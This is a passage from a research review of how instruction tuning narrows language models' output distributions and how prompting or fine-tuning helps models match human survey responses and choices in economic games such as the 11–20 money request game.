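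Additional training alone doesn't produce the effect either. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base as the instruction-tuned Qwen model and is trained on trillions of tokens of other text, mostly without instructions, and its error was 0.17. The researchers also added different fractions of the difference between the tuned and base weights to the base model. The error rose with the fraction, and at 125% it was higher than in the released model.

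Other studies measure how much variety each stage removes. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) follow two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3: "Think", which reasons at length before answering, and "Instruct", which answers directly. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints for each stage. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses the branching factor, roughly the effective number of ways a text can continue at each step. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) groups ten answers to a question by similarity and counts the groups. The measures differ, so the table is useful mainly for comparing stages within a row.

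| Model | Measure | Drop at SFT | Drop at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | Variety of meaning | 62% | 4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Variety of meaning | 38% | 23% |
| OLMo-2 7B | Branching factor | 42% | 21% |
| OLMo-2 13B | Branching factor | 15% | 26% |
| Zephyr 7B | Groups of similar answers | 7% | 7% |

No single training stage always accounts for the increase in error. Jang and colleagues found that OLMo-2's sampling error rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

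### Narrow training data

Sorensen and colleagues suggest three causes for the loss of steerability: defaults too strong for examples to override, too much training on tasks with one right answer, and overfitting to particular benchmarks. They didn't test these directly, but their own experiments and later work are relevant to all three.

After base models were trained on 3,900 sequences of single-answer tasks in the Spectrum format, their average divergence from the target distributions rose from 0.083 to 0.111. Training on the same amount of Spectrum data raised it only to 0.086. The ordinary instruction-tuned models averaged 0.228, so the small single-answer dataset reproduced only about a fifth of their increase over the base models.

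Rewarding correct answers doesn't always reduce a model's variety much. Karouzos and colleagues also tested "RL-Zero" versions of Olmo 3, which go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics, code or following instructions. These versions kept an average of 93% of the base model's variety of meaning, although those rewarded for working code kept less than those rewarded for following instructions. In the Instruct version, where reinforcement learning came after the other training stages, it alone removed 37% of the base model's variety on school maths problems. The effect of a reward seems to depend on the earlier training as well as on the task.

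The breadth of the fine-tuning data explains more of the change in variety than the training method does. Supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models reduced the variety of Olmo 3 Think's outputs. The Instruct version started from Think, and supervised fine-tuning on answers from more sources restored a median of 40% of the lost variety.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that models fitting their post-training data more closely gave less varied answers, as the theory of cross-entropy loss predicts, and that adding more such data reduced variety further. They also compared stories from released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. A larger model can fit a narrow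 dataset more closely, which would explain the reversal.

Supervised fine-tuning can also correct the problem. Skobelev and colleagues measured the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt and divided it by the same figure for human answers. On programming problems, four instruction-tuned models initially had ratios between 0.74 and 1.64, so some gave more varied answers than humans and others gave less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved the ratios toward 1, raising the low ones and lowering the high ones.

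Preference training has a separate bias toward typical answers. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which annotators preferred replies that a base model found more likely, even among equally correct ones. Suppose this adds α × log π₀(y) to a reply's reward, where π₀ is the starting model's distribution. The formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β then gives

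π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β).

If α is twice β, the exponent is 3, and a starting distribution of 50/30/20 becomes 78/17/5. Collecting more preference data wouldn't remove this bias, because the annotators do prefer the typical reply.

There is less evidence on benchmark overfitting. Karouzos and colleagues checked whether text from their 15 test tasks appeared in Olmo's post-training data. Nine tasks had almost no overlap and six had between 7% and 30%, but both groups lost variety in similar patterns. Memorised benchmarks are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the narrowing, though the check didn't test steering from examples.

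### Whether stronger defaults resist the prompt

Calling the cause a strong default partly restates the finding, and it leaves open how lasting the default is and what kind of prompt it resists. When Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to instruction-tuned models instead of base models, average divergence from the target distributions fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when they started from base models. Instruction tuning had therefore not destroyed the models' ability to represent these distributions, and a short round of training restored it.

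Tests that put a false statement in the prompt measure the resistance more directly. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), base models generally followed contradictory statements at least as much as their tuned versions did. Qwen3-8B was an exception, as its tuned version agreed with the prompt 18% more than the base model.

*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) finds that base and tuned models use largely the same attention heads when a prompt conflicts with what the model has learned, but that tuned models give less weight to brief contradicting statements. They still answer in line with a fluent, coherent passage. Tuning might therefore weaken the effect of a short label more than that of a detailed description, although these experiments concern facts and don't test this for distributions.

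### Narrow habits in base models

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) dispute the idea that post-training creates narrow answers. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, they argue that base models already have preferred answers, which fine-tuning reveals and strengthens.

Researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 ordinary instruction examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five test topics or used the images the researchers expected for those topics. The model still came to favour particular images for four of the topics. The researchers then added one example for each topic. When the example used the image the model already favoured most, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%. When the example used an implausible food image, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't adopt it, and still compared time to a river in 48% of its metaphors.

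Prompting alone also made base models' output less varied. When the prompt began a metaphor about time, Llama compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, 87% of its metaphors used a river. An assistant's opening line appears to select a narrow part of what the base model has learned. Some of the variety in base models' output may therefore come from uncertainty about what kind of document they are continuing.

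Fine-tuning can introduce new habits, however. In the same study, five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough for the model to learn it. Real post-training sets can contain far more repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about a lighthouse and a man named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The metaphor experiments are also limited to five topics, and the fine-tuning used one small model.

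The two accounts are compatible, because a model's favourite answer can come from the base model while much of the excess confidence in it comes from post-training. The base models that Jang and colleagues tested were already poor at sampling from stated probabilities over five options, and instruction tuning made them worse.

### Benefits of instruction tuning

Base models are much worse than instruction-tuned models at following plain requests. On IFEval, which checks whether replies meet explicit requirements, instruction tuning raised Gemma's score from 44% to 81%. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat replies, it raised the score from 7 to 54. Spectrum Tuning left Gemma close to the base model, at 41% and 6, so it doesn't replace instruction tuning for someone who wants a good assistant.

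Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured the fall in variety across all answers and among correct ones. On HumanEval, a coding test, less than 10% of the fall remained when they looked only at correct programs, compared with 57 to 64% on mathematics and 83% on IFEval. Post-training therefore reduced variety on HumanEval mostly by removing errors, and on IFEval mostly by making acceptable answers more alike.

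A narrow distribution is useful when a question has one right answer. The base Olmo model got 56% of school maths problems right with one answer per problem. Voting, which takes the most common of 16 answers, raised its accuracy by 24 points, still below the Think version's 93% with one answer. Voting added only 0.4 points for Think, because its answers were nearly identical. Such agreement is a weakness when the most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate.

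A model that is less influenced by its prompt can also stay more accurate. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), added context reduced performance on factual questions by 13.5 to 31.9% in three base models and by 4.5 to 15.3% in their tuned versions. The effects on World Values Survey questions were mixed.

Whether a base model or a tuned model imitates people better also depends on the behaviour. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* that base models predicted human choices better in games with repeated rounds, while tuned models did better on one-shot games and lotteries. When well-calibrated steering to one user matters, Sorensen and colleagues suggest using a base model if possible, but many companies don't give outsiders access to theirs.

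## Studies that match models to opinion surveys

Opinion surveys show what percentage of a group, such as Republicans or residents of Japan, chose each answer to a multiple-choice question. Researchers use these percentages as the target for the model's answers and usually leave them out of the prompt.

Researchers steer the model with a persona label, add similar questions and the group's true answer percentages to the prompt (few-shot steering), or fine-tune the model on answer percentages from many groups and test it on new questions.

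Much of this work uses two sets of questions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced OpinionQA, which has 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a long-running US survey. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which compares countries using the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Survey.

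### Describing opinions and sampling them

In 2024, Meister and colleagues compared ways of reading a model's answer distribution. They used both collections and a dataset of their own, in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a list of 235. The table gives the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the human answers, averaged over the three datasets, the groups, and persona and few-shot steering.

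| Model | Written percentages | List of 30 answers | Next-token probabilities | Knowledge-to-simulation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 21% |
| Opus (Anthropic) | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | 44% |
| Haiku (Anthropic) | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 9% |

A uniform guess has an error of 0.363. GPT-4's written percentages had a much lower error, but its next-token probabilities had a much higher one, at 0.550. Much of that error came from overconfidence, since rescaling the temperature cut it to 0.273. The same correction barely helped Llama 3 70B, whose error fell only to 0.469.

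The last column gives the knowledge-to-simulation gap, the percentage by which the list's error exceeds that of the written percentages. The gap can be small because the written percentages are poor, which is why GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the worst written percentages in the table, has the smallest gap. The short lists also add some error, because even 30 draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. For models with a large gap, Meister and colleagues recommend asking the model for the percentages and drawing the answers with a separate sampler.

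Adding five similar questions with the group's true percentages reduced the error of the sampled lists for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. These examples also reduced stereotyping. With only a persona label, simulated Democrats said they were "very unlikely" to read a book 13% of the time, compared with 33% for real Democrats, and the models exaggerated how much more Democrats read than Republicans.

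### When a model's description and its answer disagree

Liu and colleagues studied the same split in newer models. They asked three open models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each country, and separately to write out the percentage of the country's respondents who chose each option. On 37% of questions, the option with the highest written percentage differed from the option with the highest next-token probability.

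The written percentages and the next-token probabilities identified the most popular answer about equally well. On a score that gives partial credit for near misses, the top answers from the written percentages scored 0.77 to 0.81, and those from the next-token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.81. The written percentages were closer to the spread of human answers. On an entropy scale from 0 (one option has all the probability) to 1 (an even split), human answers averaged 0.77. The written percentages were slightly too flat, at 0.83 to 0.87, while the next-token probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

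Their proposed solution mixes the two distributions:

mixture = w × (next-token probabilities) + (1 − w) × (written percentages).

They choose the weight w by minimising a loss with two parts: the total variation between the mixture and the written percentages, and a penalty that applies when the mixture's top answer differs from the model's own. A constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, suppose a group splits 30/50/20, the model writes exactly those percentages, and its next-token probabilities are 90/8/2. With w = 0.2, the mixture is 42/41.6/16.4. Option A, the top choice in the model's own answers, now leads narrowly in the mixture too, but the error has risen from 0 to 0.12.

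Across six models and three datasets, the mixture raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but its average total variation from human opinion also rose, from 28.8% to 33.8%. The mixture is useful for summarising how a particular model will behave. The written percentages are better for only estimating a group's opinions, because the mixture favours the model's top answer even when the group prefers another. The mixture does not change the model itself, so ordinary calls still produce answers that are too concentrated.

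### Base models as simulated respondents

Instruction tuning concentrates a model's answers, as the last section described. To test how this affects surveys, *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 59 Pew questions about the economy. In one task, the models answered in free text as interviewees, and another language model assigned each reply to one of four options. In the other, the models directly wrote the percentage for each option.

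| Model | Simulated interviews: base | Simulated interviews: tuned | Written percentages: base | Written percentages: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Errors are given as total variation distance, and a uniform guess scores 0.271. When the models answered as survey respondents, the base models were much more accurate than the tuned ones, but two of the three beat the uniform guess only narrowly and the third didn't beat it. The base models did better when the score accounted for the order of the options, so their wrong answers were often close to the right ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error, 0.142, when it wrote out percentages, but it has no public base version for comparison.

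Tuning also changed how strongly the models responded to labels. Across six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants, the differences between groups' answers were about 70% as large as in the human data for the base models, and about twice as large for the tuned models. A tuned model can therefore respond strongly to a label and still miss the target, because the simulated group's members are too similar to each other and too different from other groups.

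### Fine-tuning on survey percentages

In the largest of these fine-tuning studies, Suh and colleagues trained base models on a dataset called SubPOP. The training set contains 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel, with the answers of 22 US groups defined by traits such as education, party and ideology. Each of its about 70,000 examples pairs a group with its answers to one question. The researchers left out the survey waves used in OpinionQA to test the models on new topics. They also held back 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

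Each training prompt contains a group label and a question. The researchers read the model's probabilities for the option letters and train it with LoRA to minimise the forward KL divergence from the group's real answers, averaged over questions and groups. As with the soft targets in calibration fine-tuning, the model trains on all of a group's percentages at once. They chose forward KL because it pushes the model to give probability to every answer that many people choose.

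They compared this with four kinds of prompt. Three used only a label, each in one of the wordings described earlier. The fourth added the five most similar training questions with the group's real percentages, and the model had to write its prediction in the same format.

The next table gives the Wasserstein distance for the best of the four prompts and for the fine-tuned model. The "share closed" is the part of the remaining gap that training removed. For Llama-3-70B on OpinionQA, fine-tuning cut the distance from 0.138 to 0.094. Resampling the human respondents gives a floor of 0.031, so the share is

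(0.138 − 0.094) / (0.138 − 0.031) = 41%.

| Model | OpinionQA: best prompt | OpinionQA: fine-tuned | Share closed | General Social Survey: best prompt | General Social Survey: fine-tuned | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 47% | 0.206 | 0.121 | 49% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 49% | 0.194 | 0.113 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 47% | 0.175 | 0.115 | 42% |
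| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 41% | 0.160 | 0.096 | 50% |

The best prompts for Llama-2-7B were barely better than a uniform guess, which scores 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the General Social Survey. After fine-tuning, the smallest models were more accurate than the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. But every fine-tuned model was about three times as far from the human answers as resampled respondents would be.

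On OpinionQA, the five examples did worse than the best plain label for all four models. For Llama-3-70B, the distance was 0.166 with examples and 0.138 with the label. The SubPOP result doesn't show that examples contain no useful information, because the label results came from next-token probabilities, while the few-shot results required base models to write a correctly formatted set of percentages. Meister and colleagues, who did find a benefit from examples, used chat models, which are better at following such a format, and kept the read-out the same when they added examples.

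Another baseline, Modular Pluralism, trains several models on text from different communities and uses another model to combine their outputs. It reduced the error rate in predicting the most popular answer on OpinionQA from 72.7% to 55.6%, but its distance from the full distribution of answers was 0.285, much larger than that of a uniform guess.

### How much the group label contributes

Fine-tuning could lower the error without making the model more responsive to labels. Most groups in a country answer many questions similarly, so a model could improve by learning the general pattern of survey answers. For example, it might spread its probability more evenly across the options or use the middle options more often.

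Suh and colleagues tested whether a fine-tuned model uses the group label by comparing each group's real answers with the model's predictions for other groups. In the human data, two groups' answers differ more the further apart their education levels are. The fine-tuned Llama-2-7B's predictions followed this pattern, although its training data included only two of the six education levels. The untuned model's predictions did not. Training also closed about 43% of the gap for groups absent from the training data and about 47% for groups in it. These results are good evidence that the tuned model uses the label, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from it.

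Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct estimate in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. They fine-tuned seven models of up to 32 billion parameters to match response percentages from the World Values Survey, also using a KL loss. They trained on data from 46 countries and tested on other countries, other questions or both. As a control, they replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one.

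The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so higher is better. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.613 before training and 0.823 afterwards. With random countries in the prompts, the trained model still scored 0.786, so about 82% of the gain remained without the correct label. For the other six models, between 47% and 90% remained. Naming the correct country changed the average score by at most 0.014 before training and raised it by 0.015 to 0.037 afterwards. Fine-tuning therefore made the models more responsive to the label, but in most of them the larger effect was a general shift toward human-like answers.

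The country label mattered least on new questions. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, naming the correct country added 0.02 to 0.03 to the score on new questions, compared with nearly 0.06 on questions from training. The model had to infer how countries differ on the new questions because it couldn't learn those differences in training. Answers from all the models, tuned or not, varied less between countries than people's survey answers do.

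Whether training started from the base or the instruct model made little difference to the final score. Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored far below its base version, at 0.613 compared with 0.765. After training, it scored slightly higher, at 0.823 compared with 0.812. The gain transferred to Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, where the instruct model's score rose from 0.617 to 0.767 on one set of countries. These results fit the evidence from Spectrum Tuning that a short round of training can undo much of the concentration that instruction tuning causes.

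### Longer prompts about individual people

A label such as "Republican" contains very little information about a person. Researchers who have earlier survey responses can write a much more detailed prompt for each simulated respondent.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with fine-tuning. The study used the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. For each of 1,271 people who took part in 2025, the researchers gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, that person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions from the 2026 survey that hadn't been in the 2025 one. The researchers registered their predictions in July 2026, before any of the 1,161 new respondents had answered.

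The researchers wanted to know whether simulated respondents could help survey designers choose between questions, so they mainly tested whether the model ranked the 22 questions in the right order. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The last column gives the correlation between two random halves of the human sample, as a guide to how high the model's correlations could be.

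| Quantity used to rank the questions | Prompt only | Tuned on 2025 data | Tuned on 2024 data | Two human halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Variance of answers | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and white residents | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
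| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

The prompt did about as well as fine-tuning on average answers and most group differences. Fine-tuning helped with the variance, the most direct measure here of how spread out the answers were. The poor result for ideology is hard to interpret, because conservatives and liberals in Baltimore differed little on these questions and the two halves of the human sample ranked them quite differently.

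A ranking can be correct even when the distributions don't match, and here they matched poorly. The prompted model's answers differed significantly from the human ones on 20 of the 22 questions, and the two fine-tuned versions' answers differed on 21 and all 22. The prompted model's figure for residents who walk a few times a week was 85%, while only 16% of residents gave that answer. The sampling temperature of 0.3 makes answers more concentrated, which may account for some of the missing variety.

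Fine-tuning helped much less in Baltimore than in the SubPOP tests, but the baselines were very different. The SubPOP baseline was a base model given a short label or five examples. The Baltimore baseline was a stronger model that already had hundreds of answers from each person, so training had less to add about how groups differ.

Prompting a model with real people's earlier answers can also make its simulated population's answers more varied. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave Llama 3.1 70B real people's answers to a personality questionnaire and asked it to complete another questionnaire as each person. The entropy of the model's answers averaged 1.24 bits without any personal information and 2.01 bits with each person's answers to one questionnaire in the prompt, compared with 2.20 bits for real people.

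Much of this variety could come from the prompts, since each one describes a different person. Even if the model's answers to each prompt vary little, its answers can still vary across the population. But they don't necessarily match the answers of the real individuals. The correlation between a person's simulated and real scores averaged only about 0.20 for this model on one earlier questionnaire, and 0.42 in a test with fourteen questionnaires.

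Small changes to a profile can also affect agreement with individuals and fit to the population's distribution differently. Huang and Lee had three models predict two vaccine attitudes for 340 Americans from six background facts. Putting party identification first in a formal survey-style prompt improved agreement with individuals on one question in two of the models. Huang and Lee warn that such changes can worsen the fit to the population's distribution.

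### The human data that fine-tuning needs

Fine-tuning needs measured answers from people, and simulation is often meant to avoid the expense of collecting them. The amount of data needed depends on the task. Models trained on a random quarter of the SubPOP data improved 72 to 78% as much as those trained on all of it. Suh and colleagues extrapolate from this trend to estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data as SubPOP contains to reduce its distance on OpinionQA from 0.096 to 0.07, which is still more than twice the human floor.

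Matching only the amount of variety in people's answers is much easier than matching the full distribution. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on individual answers from three surveys. They measured how often two answers agree and divided the model's rate by the rate for people, the same kind of ratio they used in their programming tests. For example, two people from a group that splits 50/30/20 agree 38% of the time. Two answers from a model that splits 90/8/2 agree 82% of the time, so the ratio is 2.15.

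Before training, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Smaller training sets could move the ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to the human level, but its ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22 early in training, then fell with more data. A ratio of 1 is a weak test of fit, because a model that answers 20/30/50 has the same ratio as one that correctly answers 50/30/20.

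Some of the benefit of training comes from correcting overconfidence, which takes very little data. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on OpinionQA and cut its average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on unseen questions. Choosing a single temperature for all questions reduced it to 0.17, more than half of that improvement. Temperature can't change how the options rank by probability, so the rest of the improvement required other changes. As a side effect, training the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud* reduced its ability to write creatively.

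A researcher who already has some answers to a survey question can use them directly instead of fine-tuning a model on them. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2025) compares the two approaches on five surveys, testing how close a small sample of respondents, and a model fine-tuned on that sample, come to the full survey. The average Wasserstein distance from the full survey was 0.135 for the raw sample. For Qwen3-4B, it was 0.121 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.808 with prompting alone. For Llama-3-8B, it was 0.139 after ordinary fine-tuning, slightly worse than the raw sample.

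Their own method does better by sharing information between groups. After ordinary fine-tuning, it works as follows:

1. Find pairs of groups that differ in one trait, such as rural and urban residents of the same age and sex.
2. Estimate the typical shift in answers that goes with this trait, using all such pairs.
3. Apply the shift to the model's prediction for the larger group in a pair.
4. Train the model's prediction for the smaller group toward the result.

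This reduced Qwen3-4B's distance to 0.106. Across the experiments, the method needed 53 to 69% fewer respondents than a raw sample to reach the same accuracy. It assumes that a trait shifts answers in about the same way whatever a person's other traits are. This will sometimes be false, for instance if living in a city changes the views of young people but not of old people.

No such sample exists for a question that nobody has asked, so fine-tuning is more valuable when it transfers to new questions. Huang and colleagues also ran three of the tests from Cao and colleagues on newer models. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-4B's average distance from 0.106 to 0.075, and their method reduced it to 0.065.

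### Whether a good match shows understanding of a group

A model can match a group's answers without knowing much about the group. In the country rankings by Liu and colleagues, the percentages that OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct wrote matched Mongolians' answers better than those of almost any other country, although the model's training data contained virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so a model that writes similar percentages for every option, whatever the country, will appear to represent Mongolians well. Comparing each country's score with that of a uniform guess would help reveal such cases.

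Memory of published results is another possible explanation. Bafna and colleagues point out that most evaluations use questions that were asked, and often published, before the models were trained. Their own design rules out memory of the 2026 answers. Ten of their 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, but the rank correlation for average answers was higher without them, at 0.80 compared with 0.71.

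Comparisons with people set a fairly low standard. Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate the percentages for US groups on the political and book questions. The workers' average error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's written percentages. But people are known to judge their political opponents' views poorly, and few researchers would accept such guesses in place of a survey.

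Having a lot of information about a place can make a model's simulation of its residents less accurate. In the Baltimore study, the prompted model predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about the Homeland neighbourhood. In the survey, 56% said they knew nothing about it.

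## Studies that match models to human choices in experiments

In many economics and psychology experiments, people's earnings depend on their choices, and the share of people who made each choice can serve as a target distribution. A researcher can also change the rules or payoffs and check whether a model's choices change as people's do, which is harder to do with survey questions.

### The 11–20 money request game

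In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) tried many ways of steering language models in a single two-player game. Each player requests a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

The obvious request is 20, which economists call level-0 play. A level-1 player expects the other to request 20 and so requests 19, hoping to earn 39. A level-2 player expects 19 and requests 18, and so on down to 11. The human target comes from a 2012 study by Arad and Rubinstein, in which 108 people played the game and typically requested 17, which is level 3.

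No single request is best against every opponent, so players randomise their requests in the game's equilibrium. If the other player requests 20 with a probability of 5%, requesting 19 earns an average of 19 + 20 × 0.05 = 20, the same as requesting 20. Repeating this calculation gives probabilities of 5% for 20, 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% each for 16 and 15. A model that always makes the same request therefore doesn't match the equilibrium or the way people play.

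In early 2024, Gao and colleagues gave the rules to eight models in 1,000 separate sessions each. All but GPT-3.5 mostly requested 19 or 20, and GPT-4 requested 19 every time. GPT-3.5's requests varied more than people's.

### Steering toward the human players

The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the human answers and those of two of the models under each method. The divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap.

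| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.503 | 0.417 |
| Told to play as a rational player | 0.503 | 0.535 |
| Told to play as a human | 0.503 | 0.528 |
| Told to think step by step | 0.502 | 0.400 |
| Three examples: 18, 19 and 20 | 0.392 | 0.223 |
| Three examples: 11, 12 and 13 | 0.484 | 0.578 |
| Original article supplied by retrieval | 0.128 | 0.204 |
| Fine-tuned on the human answers | 0.015 (GPT-4o) | 0.030 |

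Role prompts had no effect on GPT-4, which still requested 19 every time, and made GPT-3.5's requests less like people's. Translating the rules into Chinese, which shouldn't matter, changed GPT-4's usual request to 20.

The researchers tested demographic personas by recruiting 143 new American players and putting each person's age, income, religion and other details in a prompt. This did not make the models' answers more varied or more human-like.

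Each worked example paired a request with the reasoning behind it, and the models' requests clustered near those in the examples. Given examples requesting 11, 12 and 13, GPT-3.5 requested 14 every time. This is a weak test of what examples can do, because neither set of examples matched the proportions of human requests. An ideal Bayesian predictor would also shift its predictions toward three examples from one end of the range.

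Retrieval gave the models access to Arad and Rubinstein's article, which reports the human results. GPT-4's divergence from those results fell by about three quarters but remained far larger than chance would produce. The prompts for this test contained little beyond the game itself and included no clear instruction to match the human results, which may explain part of the remaining divergence.

For fine-tuning, the researchers built a dataset of 108 answers in the same proportions as the human answers, with reasons reconstructed from the article. Fine-tuned GPT-4o was the only model whose answers they couldn't statistically distinguish from the human ones (p = 0.34). Its divergence of 0.015 is close to the roughly 0.01 expected from sampling noise in 108 answers. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from the human ones (p = 0.012), but its divergence was also small, so the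 two models' results are more similar than the significance tests suggest.

Gao and colleagues warn that GPT-4o may only be copying its training data, since the target was the same set of answers it had trained on. The result shows that fine-tuning can teach the model this distribution, but it provides no evidence about other games. The match also wasn't very stable. When the researchers repeated the test in October 2024, the model's answers diverged from its earlier ones by 0.06, four times the original divergence between its answers and people's.

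### Centaur

Training on many experiments might teach a model something more general. To predict behaviour across tasks, Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 on a large collection of human choices from psychology experiments.

Gao and colleagues had Centaur play the 11–20 game. Its requests were varied and diverged from the human players' by 0.201, less than those of any of the eight original models given only the rules. They were still clearly distinguishable from the human requests, and GPT-4 came closer when given the original article. Some of the explanations Centaur wrote also relied on incorrect rules, such as a bonus for requesting one shekel more than the other player.

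One game is limited evidence of how Centaur behaves in general. Training on many experiments can improve predictions for other experiments. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, cites a 2025 study by Kolluri and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned on past social-science experiments matched human response distributions 36% better than its base model and 15% better than GPT-4o.

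### A mixture of prompts for the same game

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, later fitted GPT-4o to the same human data without changing any weights. They wrote prompts that described different depths of strategic reasoning, ran the game with each one, and searched for the mixture of prompts whose combined answers came closest to Arad and Rubinstein's data. The best mixture matched the human distribution closely, whereas GPT-4o given only the rules always requests 19.

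As in the earlier two-coin example, each prompt needs to specify only one type of player, and the variety comes from the mixture. Choosing the mixture requires human answers, as fine-tuning does.

Manning and Horton also tested the mixture in other games. In four new games with ranges such as 1 to 7, its prediction error was 53 to 73% lower than that of GPT-4o given no extra instructions. They then defined 883,320 further games by varying the range, the bonus and other rules, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, the mixture gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, and 1.38 times as much as the equilibrium did.

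Prompts unrelated to strategic reasoning, such as mixtures of historical figures, Myers-Briggs personality types or instructions to pick particular numbers, could sometimes match one version of the game but failed on others. An instruction to choose 17, for example, gives no guidance when the range is 1 to 7. Researchers therefore can't use a good fit to one distribution to predict which prompt will work elsewhere.

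These results limit Gao and colleagues' conclusion that nearly every method fails. The prompts they tried didn't reproduce the human distribution, but the model could produce it when its instructions varied in the right way.

GPT-4o is an old model. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* tests newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026), on a five-player version of the game and related games. Its prompts state how deeply the opponents reason, so the paper measures whether a model responds well to a described opponent rather than whether its choices match people's.

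### Training on a stated utility function

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) wanted models to follow a chosen set of preferences, not necessarily human ones. They first compared GPT-4o with 112 human participants in three games, each with six sets of payoffs.

In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player chooses to cooperate or defect, and the other sees that choice before making the same decision. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but the second player always earns more by defecting. In the trust game, one player can invest with another, who either returns part of the gain or keeps it all. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split, and both get very little if the other rejects it.

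The last two columns of the table show versions of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned, as described below.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | "Rational" version | "Moral" version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
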